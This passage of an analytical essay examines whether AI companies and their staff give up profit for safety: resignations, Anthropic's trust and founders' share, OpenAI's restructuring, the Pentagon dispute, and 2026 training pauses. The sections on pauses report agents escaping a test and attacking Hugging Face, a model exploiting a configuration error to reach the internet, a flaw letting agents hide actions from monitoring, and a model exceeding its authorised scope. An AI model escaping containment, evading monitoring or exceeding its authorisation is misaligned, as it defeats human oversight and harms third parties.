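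How much people give up by leaving also depends on where they go. Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic, a competitor. Sutskever founded a new AI company, which investors valued at $32 billion within a year. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI in 2021 to start a company that they presented as more responsible, and it is now one of the leaders in the race. All of these people may have been sincere, and Anthropic may well be more careful than OpenAI, but they gave up far less than Coxon did, because a job at a rival or a company of their own could make them as rich as staying would have. Departures like theirs can also add a competitor to the race.

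Employees can also stay and give away the money they earn. The L.A. Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026) reports that pledges by Anthropic's founders and employees, together with a planned company fund, will direct about a fifth of the company's stock to public benefit. At the $1.3 trillion valuation on its first day of trading, that would be about $260 billion. People who keep these pledges will have shown, at real cost to themselves, that they care about others. But giving away money earned by building AI is different from holding back from building it, and does not reduce the risk.

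A pledge to donate can even make restraint seem less justified to the person who made it. Suppose an employee has promised to give away 80% of her shares. If a delay would reduce the value of her shares by $1 million, she would lose only $200,000 herself, which should make the delay easier to accept. But the charities would lose $800,000, and she may feel that she ought to hurry for their sake.

### Refusals that nobody sees

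All these cases became public because somebody resigned, refused or signed in public. An engineer who quietly asks to move off a dangerous project doesn't appear in the news, and neither does one who talks her manager out of it. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit terms forbade people to admit they had agreed to keep quiet, so we can't infer anything about the reasons of people who left before then from their silence. For much the same reason, the interviews with AI company staff that Mowshowitz discusses are mostly with people who have already left.

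Nobody knows how many employees of AI companies decided that they ought to leave but stayed for their shares. Concern for humanity sometimes outweighs self-interest inside these companies, but without that number we can't say how often.

Even public departures can be hard to interpret. Global News reported that Sharma's resignation letter mentioned AI, bioterrorism and several other crises, and that he said he wanted to write and study poetry. Someone who was already tired of a job gives up less by leaving it than the salary suggests.

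The largest gap in the record of what people have given up is probably those who never joined an AI company. People who worry most about advanced AI may refuse to apply, leaving the companies with staff who are more willing to do the work. If a hundred engineers each turned down a $1 million job because they thought it was dangerous, and one employee gave up $5 million by resigning in public, the engineers would together have given up twenty times as much, but newspapers would report only the resignation.

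## Company pledges and legal structures meant to serve humanity

A company's founders can write restraint into its legal structure while it is small and hope that the structure holds once the company is worth a trillion dollars. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried this. Founders have more power in this respect than an engineer who turns down a dangerous job, because the engineer can't stop somebody else from taking it.

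The people who make a promise can usually change it later. Suppose a company promises to stop if its models become too dangerous, and three years later stopping would cost it $10 billion. If the directors can rewrite the promise and nobody can punish them for it, a company that cares only about profit will rewrite it. To make its promise binding, a company has to give somebody else the power to penalise it or replace the people in charge.

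### Who can enforce a company's promise

AI companies have used five main devices, the simplest of which is a published promise to stop. A non-profit parent controls the business and has a legal duty to pursue a charitable purpose. Capped returns limit what investors can earn, and anything above the cap goes to the non-profit. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. A trust can hold special shares that let its trustees appoint directors.

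| Device | Who can enforce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-profit parent** | Its directors and state attorneys general | Staff and investors can take the business elsewhere |
| **Capped returns** | The non-profit that is owed the excess | The non-profit and the investors can agree to lift the cap |
| **Public benefit corporation** | Shareholders with a large enough stake | The public can't sue |
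| **Trust that appoints directors** | The trustees, through the directors they choose | Other people may be able to change the trust |
| **Published promise to stop** | Usually nobody outside the company | The company can rewrite it |

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated public benefit. Shareholders can sue directors who fail to do this, but only if they own at least 2% of the company. If the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. In a listed company worth $1.5 trillion, 2% would be $30 billion, so the lower threshold would allow a wealthy person worried about AI to buy enough shares to sue. She would probably lose, because Delaware courts uphold any informed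 and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. People who own no shares can't sue on this ground, even if the company's models endanger them.

Public benefit corporation status is more useful to directors who already want to show restraint. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Musk's offer was so high that the directors' duty to shareholders would have required them to sell even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run the company. The directors of a public benefit corporation could also have considered the public. Few such companies have listed their shares, and those that have, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are tiny compared with OpenAI or Anthropic.

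### OpenAI from charter to restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In its 2018 charter, it wrote that it feared the late stages of AGI development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

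If every company kept such a promise, the leader could slow down as it neared AGI without fearing that a rival would overtake it. But OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival was safe enough and close enough to success, and no rival could sue it for deciding wrongly. OpenAI would also lose the most by keeping the promise when AGI was near, since it would have to stop competing just before it might have succeeded.

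In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company under its non-profit's control to raise money. The company's first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the cap was meant to remove its incentive to capture value without limit and "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous".

Suppose an investor puts in $100 million and returns are capped at 100 times that, or $10 billion. A careful launch would certainly make the stake worth $10 billion, while a reckless one has an even chance of making it worth $40 billion or nothing. Without the cap, the reckless launch is worth $20 billion on average, so the investor prefers it. With the cap, it is worth only $5 billion, so the investor prefers the careful launch. But if the careful launch would make the stake worth $2 billion and the reckless one had an even chance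 of making it worth $8 billion or nothing, the investor would prefer the reckless launch with or without the cap. The cap can change the investor's incentive only when the stake could grow to more than 100 times the original investment.

The board of OpenAI's non-profit used its strongest power in November 2023, when it dismissed chief executive Sam Altman. Investors had no vote, not even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion. But the board gave in and reinstated him after nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him soon left the board.

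After Altman's return, the board kept the same legal powers but had much less power in practice, because the staff and the main investor had shown that they could rebuild the company elsewhere. A board's threat to dismiss a chief executive is credible only if the board would still control something valuable afterwards. The board might have kept more of the staff on its side if it could have pointed to a danger that Altman was ignoring.

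In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the non-profit would no longer control the business. Former employees and civic groups objected, and in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the company dropped that part of the plan. In October 2025 it completed a restructuring that turned the business into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap on returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Microsoft held about 27%.

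The attorneys general attached conditions before they agreed not to oppose the change:

- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore the shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's safety committee can order the company to reduce a risk, and can halt the release of a model.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's own board.
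- The company must warn the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance.

On paper, the first condition is stronger than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation, which lets directors balance the public's interests against profit. It also gives public officials a specific promise to enforce. But much depends on what counts as a safety question, and directors who want to launch six months early could call that a commercial decision. At the time of the restructuring, everyone on the foundation's board except the safety committee's chair also sat on the company's board, so most of the foundation's directors were supervising themselves. The foundation also has a financial reason to favour a launch, because it owns shares in OpenAI and can pay for more charitable work if the company earns more.

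OpenAI could also ask the attorneys general to ease the terms of the agreement. One scholar told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't be surprised if it did so, should the structure make it hard to list at a reasonable valuation. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and donated to it, sued to undo the restructuring. His lawsuit did not settle whether the restructuring was lawful, because the judge dismissed the case after a jury found that he had sued too late (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*).

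OpenAI also weakened its public promises. According to Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, the company removed the word "safely" from its mission statement. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, dates the largest cut to 2024, when OpenAI reduced several sentences to the single aim that AGI should benefit "all of humanity". A shorter statement gives people less to cite when they try to hold the company to its mission, though it doesn't necessarily make the company reckless.

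OpenAI left its 2018 promise to help a safer rival out of the principles it published in April 2026, according to Euronews (2026). Altman had written on his blog that month that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer was to share the technology so that nobody held the ring. This is a real objection to the 2018 promise, because if every company helped the leader, the leader could end up with no competitors. But OpenAI could have promised instead to slow down together with its rivals. By dropping the promise, it left itself free to keep racing in the situation that had worried it in 2018.

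OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026 but was still private at the end of November. It had just raised $11 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut* reports that OpenAI has no plans to list before 2027. Its president, Greg Brockman, thinks it will be ready to list that year, according to Sostav's *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*.

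### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". In 2023 it added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect some of the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, so that they can consider the public when the company's decisions have effects far beyond its own business.

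The trust gradually gained the power to elect directors and now elects four of the seven. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains that the trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They do not run the company, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they can't dismiss the chief executive themselves. They would have to elect directors willing to do it.

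When Anthropic listed in November 2026, it issued a single special share to a company owned by its seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, however many ordinary shares Anthropic issues later. The founders own roughly 9% of the stock, judging by the holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, but the special share lets them choose the three directors whom the trust does not elect. Each founder has one vote on how to use the special share, and a majority normally decides, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Dario Amodei therefore normally needs three of the others to agree with him.

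The trust's majority of four directors out of seven is also less secure than it looks. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust can't appoint or remove one of its four directors without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. If the trust and the founders disagreed about a launch, each side could have three directors it had chosen freely, and a director both had accepted would cast the deciding vote. This protects the founders somewhat from a rash trust, but also makes it harder for the trust to overrule them.

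Critics worried about the trust before the founders received their special share. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objects that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had never shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The trust's designers had intended some of this. Their *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes letting a large majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, as a safeguard for an untested experiment. The required majority would grow as the trust gained power.

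That safeguard is sensible if the trustees turn out to be incompetent, but an investor facing a costly pause has a strong motive to think they are. The size of the majority therefore matters, as does who can vote. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) complained in October that the public could not read the trust agreement or a related voting agreement, which might limit whom the trustees can appoint. At the time, one of the trust's four board seats was empty, and the chief executive could break tied votes.

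After reading the filing for the listing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees vote on such matters through special shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Staff who have pledged more therefore have more power, though they may still disagree with the trustees about safety. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Its appointees include Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, though Narasimhan has spent years getting risky products approved by regulators.

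If fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' special share disappears, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The trust would keep its seats. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for a buyer to take over the whole board at once.

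Anthropic sold its investors a stake in its profits but little control. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock, but their shares carry no general vote, and neither do those that seven technology companies bought alongside the listing. These companies can still influence Anthropic as suppliers. Zinner reports that Anthropic owes roughly $900 billion under contracts, almost all of it for computing, including about $70.7 billion due in the year after 30 September 2026. These payments give Anthropic a reason to keep selling regardless of who sits on its board.

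The listing also gave Anthropic more room to slow down. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, by Mowshowitz's figures, and Zinner puts its proceeds from the sale at about $117 billion after costs. The total is about three and a half times the contract payments due in that first year. Anthropic could hold back a new model for some months, keep selling its old ones, and still pay its suppliers. A long pause would be harder because of the payments due after that year.

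### What the founders have promised to give away

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation* puts each founder's stake at about $20 billion, so the pledges total roughly $112 billion and would leave each founder with about $4 billion.

*Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing described its founders' giving pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided when they will give the money, to whom, or in what amounts, and no charity can sue them for it. Breaking such a public promise would hurt their reputations considerably, but they could delay for decades without clearly breaking it.

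In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new fund, which held about $74 billion in stock by late November. But Anthropic owns the fund outright, so no independent trustee can sue the company over how it spends the money.

For every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a set baseline, the board may add another 2% of the company's shares to the fund. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion and Anthropic grew to $2.25 trillion, the fund could rise from $75 billion to about $158 billion. This would be generous, but like the employees' pledges, it gives people who care about good causes more reason to want the company to grow.

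### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's closest equivalent to OpenAI's promise to step aside was its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy set out levels of danger, modelled on the safety levels for laboratories that handle germs, and the safeguards each level would need. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if its models became more dangerous before the matching safeguards were ready. The board could change the policy after consulting the trust, so the promise bound the company's managers more tightly than its directors.

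The policy led Anthropic to do extra work on safety but did not make it stop development. In May 2025 the company applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. But about a week earlier, the company had narrowed the security standard for that level of safeguards, so that it no longer had to protect the model against some of its own employees.

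Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unconditional promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes safety goals for itself and regular reports on the risks of its models. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan told Time that stopping would not have helped anyone. The company also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that governments had done less than it had hoped.

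The first argument has some force. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is level with a rival can't reduce the risk by pausing if the rival races regardless. An unconditional promise is also easy to exploit, because a rival can race without worrying about the response.

Critics replied that rivals had existed in 2023 too, and that a promise to pause mattered only under competition. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, took the change as a sign that methods for measuring and reducing the risks were falling behind the models. He also feared that without fixed limits the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that caused alarm.

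Since leads in AI are short, the new condition will seldom require much, and Anthropic will judge for itself whether its lead is significant. A promise to pause whenever named rivals also paused, with inspectors to check, would have addressed the worry about acting alone while still committing the company to something. Anthropic also benefited from the old promise for two and a half years, since Amodei himself says that responsible practices attract recruits. It changed the promise before it had to make the full sacrifice required to keep it. That is a good reason to give less credit to its next promise, though it doesn't show that the old one was insincere in 2023.

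### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other leading American developers are parts of ordinary companies whose founders have most of the power. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of the votes in Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure after Google bought the company in 2014, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Google put the motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, as Boston 25 News recalls, but the motto had no legal force there.

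In 2025 Meta published a framework in which it said it would stop developing a system that posed a critical risk it could not reduce. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60% of the votes at Meta, so he could keep or drop that promise even if every other shareholder objected.

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, but it had dropped that status by May 2024, while he was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which Musk controls and which raised $86 billion when it listed in June 2026, according to KSL's *Artificial intelligence giant Anthropic files papers to sell shares to the public*. How quickly xAI dropped the legal status shows that it means little when one person controls the votes and no longer wants it.

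Anthropic's special founders' share resembles the arrangements of Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, as *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out. The main difference is that Anthropic has a trust with the right to appoint most of its directors, while nobody independent of Zuckerberg or Musk has that right at their companies.

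### Whether the structures hold when money is at stake

The record so far supports a fairly pessimistic view of these pledges and structures. OpenAI lifted its cap on returns and withdrew its promise to step aside, Anthropic made its promise to pause conditional, and xAI stopped being a public benefit corporation. In each case, the people who stood to lose from restraint could change the rule themselves or persuade their investors to agree to the change.

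The best evidence on the other side is that OpenAI dropped its December 2024 plan to end its non-profit's control of the company. It did so after talks with two attorneys general who could have taken it to court. An ordinary company would not have needed their consent. They had this power because OpenAI started as a charity, and they have no similar power over Anthropic, which did not start as one.

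Anthropic's trust has not yet faced a public test, and its directors are not known to have blocked a launch that the founders wanted. That is weak evidence that the trust is ineffective, because founders may quietly drop a plan that they expect the board to reject. But if the trust tried to remove Amodei, it could face the kind of revolt that OpenAI's board faced. Mint cites an estimate that about 2,800 Anthropic employees hold vested shares worth at least $1 million each, and many of them might side with whoever seemed more likely to protect the share price.

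These structures help most when leaders already want to hold back. In an ordinary company, investors could replace an executive who gave up billions of dollars to protect strangers. At Anthropic, the public shareholders can't outvote the founders, even if all of those shareholders vote together. But the founders' votes would also protect them if they stopped caring about strangers. The trust would probably need the support of a director the founders had helped choose in order to overrule them.

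## Refusals, pauses and calls to slow down by AI companies in 2026

In 2026 the leaders of AI companies had to choose several times between caution and profit, and usually no law required either one. Anthropic refused to let the American military use its AI for two purposes. OpenAI twice stopped training its best models, and Anthropic put off training its next one. The heads of both companies also asked the whole industry to slow down. Most of what we know about their reasons comes from the companies themselves, so it is safer, as with the employees, to look at what they gave up and what that achieved.

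### Two uses that Anthropic refused the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, later wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) calls mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights, but objects to autonomous weapons on the narrower ground that today's models are too unreliable for them.

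The department had threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk if it didn't give way. On 27 February 2026 Hegseth announced that he would apply the label. On 3 March he barred Anthropic's products from defence contracts under two laws (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026).

The contract was worth about 1% of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026, so losing it was a small sacrifice, but Anthropic also risked a much larger loss. Hegseth implied that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, and Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic with computing, both sell cloud services to the military. Anthropic replied that he had no legal authority to impose this, but it couldn't be sure he would accept that. For a company worth $400 billion, even a 1% chance of losing half its value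 is an expected loss of $2 billion, or ten times the value of the contract.

Anthropic also gained from its refusal. American downloads of Claude jumped, and employees who had joined for the company's principles had a reason to stay. Later in the year, Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $965 billion, so the dispute can't have frightened investors much. But nobody could have counted on these gains in February. A firm that cared only about profit would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms, unless it feared a revolt by its staff. The refusal is therefore some of the better evidence that an AI company's leaders will risk a serious loss on principle.

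The refusal seems to have changed little about what the military can do. OpenAI agreed to its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Altman said OpenAI's contract also prohibited mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, though Anthropic says OpenAI later called the announcement confusing. The Pentagon kept using Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, its two exceptions had never affected a mission.

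Anthropic challenged both bans in court. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck one down as unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, because the law behind it doesn't require a supplier to have hostile motives. The majority accepted the department's concern that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, which could cost lives. It also concluded that Hegseth was responding to a refused contract term rather than to Anthropic's campaigning on AI safety, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

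On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the government.

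An AI supplier that insists on limits to military use can now lose all its defence work, however good its motives. Unless the court intervenes, this kind of restraint will be more expensive for every AI company. Rules can change what is in a company's interest, and these rules favour companies that set no limits.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

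In September another research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models and stopped using them internally. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found ways to reach the live internet, and OpenAI says it fixed the flaws they used.

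Outsiders have confirmed only part of this account. Two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

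An 11-day pause costs a company like OpenAI fairly little, and another escape could cost it a great deal. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any that had suffered damage might sue. A firm interested only in profit would also have paused, just as an airline grounds a plane with a faulty engine. The pauses are therefore good evidence that self-interest can favour restraint, but weak evidence of concern for humanity. They also suggest that this kind of restraint ends once a company believes it has fixed the problem, which is when OpenAI resumed training.

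In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Shelving it probably cost more than the pauses, because OpenAI gave up a new product just after Anthropic had released one. But businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI might have struggled to sell the model anyway.

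### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic also had incidents, which Amodei describes as similar but less severe. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Like OpenAI's pauses, these measures protected the company as well as the public.

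Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, is a better example of restraint that required a sacrifice. Anthropic held it back from February to June 2026, much longer than any of the pauses, and Amodei later said that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post otherwise scathing about Anthropic, reports both the delay and his remark. But the estimate of the lost lead is Amodei's own, and Anthropic must have earned some goodwill by sharing the model with selected organisations. An unauthorised group also got access on the day Anthropic announced the model.

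Anthropic then postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, saying it wanted to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had reassigned dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was reassigning more than 100 others, while small-scale research continued. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and his staff had used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues.

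The delay is probably real, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing for the stock-market listing, where a false statement could expose it to lawsuits. However, as Tech Trenches points out, Anthropic is the only source for both the planned date and the delay, and will decide for itself when it is ready.

The cost of the delay is harder to estimate. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would use up half its lead. But Anthropic can use the computers it had set aside for training to serve paying customers in the meantime, and the research that continued may let it catch up later. Investors didn't seem alarmed, since the shares were up about 8% in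 early trading on the day Amodei described the delay. But index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the news.

The delay did not obviously slow anyone else. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic also kept selling models, and released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. By the end of November, the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. That pause could cost more than the training delay, because it affects products closer to sale.

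Anthropic also announced that it would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then build still better ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, says the 14-day offer nearly leaves him speechless. He supposes that self-improvement might reach a critical level in only six more generations of Claude.

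Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, but the actual delay would be shorter because researchers can keep using the previous model. If each new model doubled their speed, 14 days without it would set them back only seven days, or six weeks over six generations. On the same assumption, the waits Amodei wants the law to require would add six to nine months. That would be worthwhile, but well short of the extra year or two he says could greatly reduce the risk.

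### Amodei's three steps and the replies

Amodei gave two reasons for his September call to slow down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that a swarm of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought that a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach safety researchers much. Today's models are worth studying, so extra time would be useful. He did not ask companies to stop training, and proposed three steps:

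1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. This depends on rivals, and also on governments, because some agreements between competitors would be legally difficult without their support.
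3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, which requires some way of checking that each side complies.

Anthropic's unilateral commitment to give outside evaluators access doesn't slow AI down, though in Fudenberg and Koh's model this kind of openness makes a truce easier to sustain. Anthropic gave METR access, and METR reported in November that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. But Tech Trenches says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the commitment but finds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

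Other AI executives replied quickly. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and said that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, according to Alberto. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed the essay but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would help against criminals who misuse AI products, but it would do nothing about self-improvement, which happens inside the companies before a product is released.

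Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, pointing out that Meta had already delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). But a company that delays its own model can't stop a less careful rival from releasing one, so his argument would hold only if every company were that careful.

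President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance. This hostile reading has some basis, because Amodei wants the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. China would have to slow down while still behind, and in Roussel and colleagues' model the weaker side is harder to persuade.

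Both governments later moved a little towards what Amodei wanted. The White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and its voluntary accord with American companies encouraged measures similar to embedded evaluators, according to Amodei. Neither the hotline nor the accord limits how fast a company may advance.

On 30 November OpenAI published its own appeal, *People must remain in control of the future*. The company said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every leading company to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches notes that the appeal sets no threshold, timeline or means of enforcement. Without these, a company could conclude each time that it was still in control, and so keep the commitment without ever slowing down.

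### Who would gain from a slowdown

Executives may want a slowdown because they are afraid for humanity. They may also fear lawsuits and lost trust, want to save money, hope to write the rules themselves, or want to keep smaller rivals out. All of these motives could produce the same essay, and one person can have several of them. Some future evidence would fit one explanation better than the others:

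| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| **Concern for humanity** | The company keeps holding back after a rival overtakes it, with no incident or customer pushing it to |
| **Fear of liability or lost trust** | Its pauses follow incidents and end when the immediate problem is fixed, and it asks for legal protection |
| **Rising costs** | It cuts its orders for computing when it slows down |
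| **A wish to shape regulation** | It asks lawmakers in private for weaker rules than it supports in public |
| **Protection of incumbents** | It supports rules that burden challengers most, and opposes exemptions for them |

Fear of liability and lost trust explains OpenAI's two pauses well. It explains Anthropic's training delay less well because no incident preceded it, although a stolen model would be a disaster for the company too. Amodei also argues that complying with AI regulations should not protect a company from being sued for negligence, a position that an executive who mainly feared lawsuits would be unlikely to take.

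The case that rising costs explain the calls to slow down is weak so far. A six-week delay doesn't cancel Anthropic's huge computing contracts. A slowdown across the whole industry could still save companies money, because none would have to train a larger model just to keep up. But stock-market investors give companies a financial reason not to call for one. Martin observes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that AI shares fell after the September calls, when Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to list at valuations above a trillion dollars. Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing.

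Tech Trenches finds it suspicious that Anthropic's warnings keep appearing close to product launches and fundraising, though the blogger concedes that he can't prove anyone timed the warnings this way. Amodei's September essay came ten days before a new Claude model, and its sequel came eleven days after the company's shares began trading. Anthropic released several models in 2026, raised $65 billion privately, filed for a listing twice and then listed, so a warning published on almost any date would have been close to one of these events.

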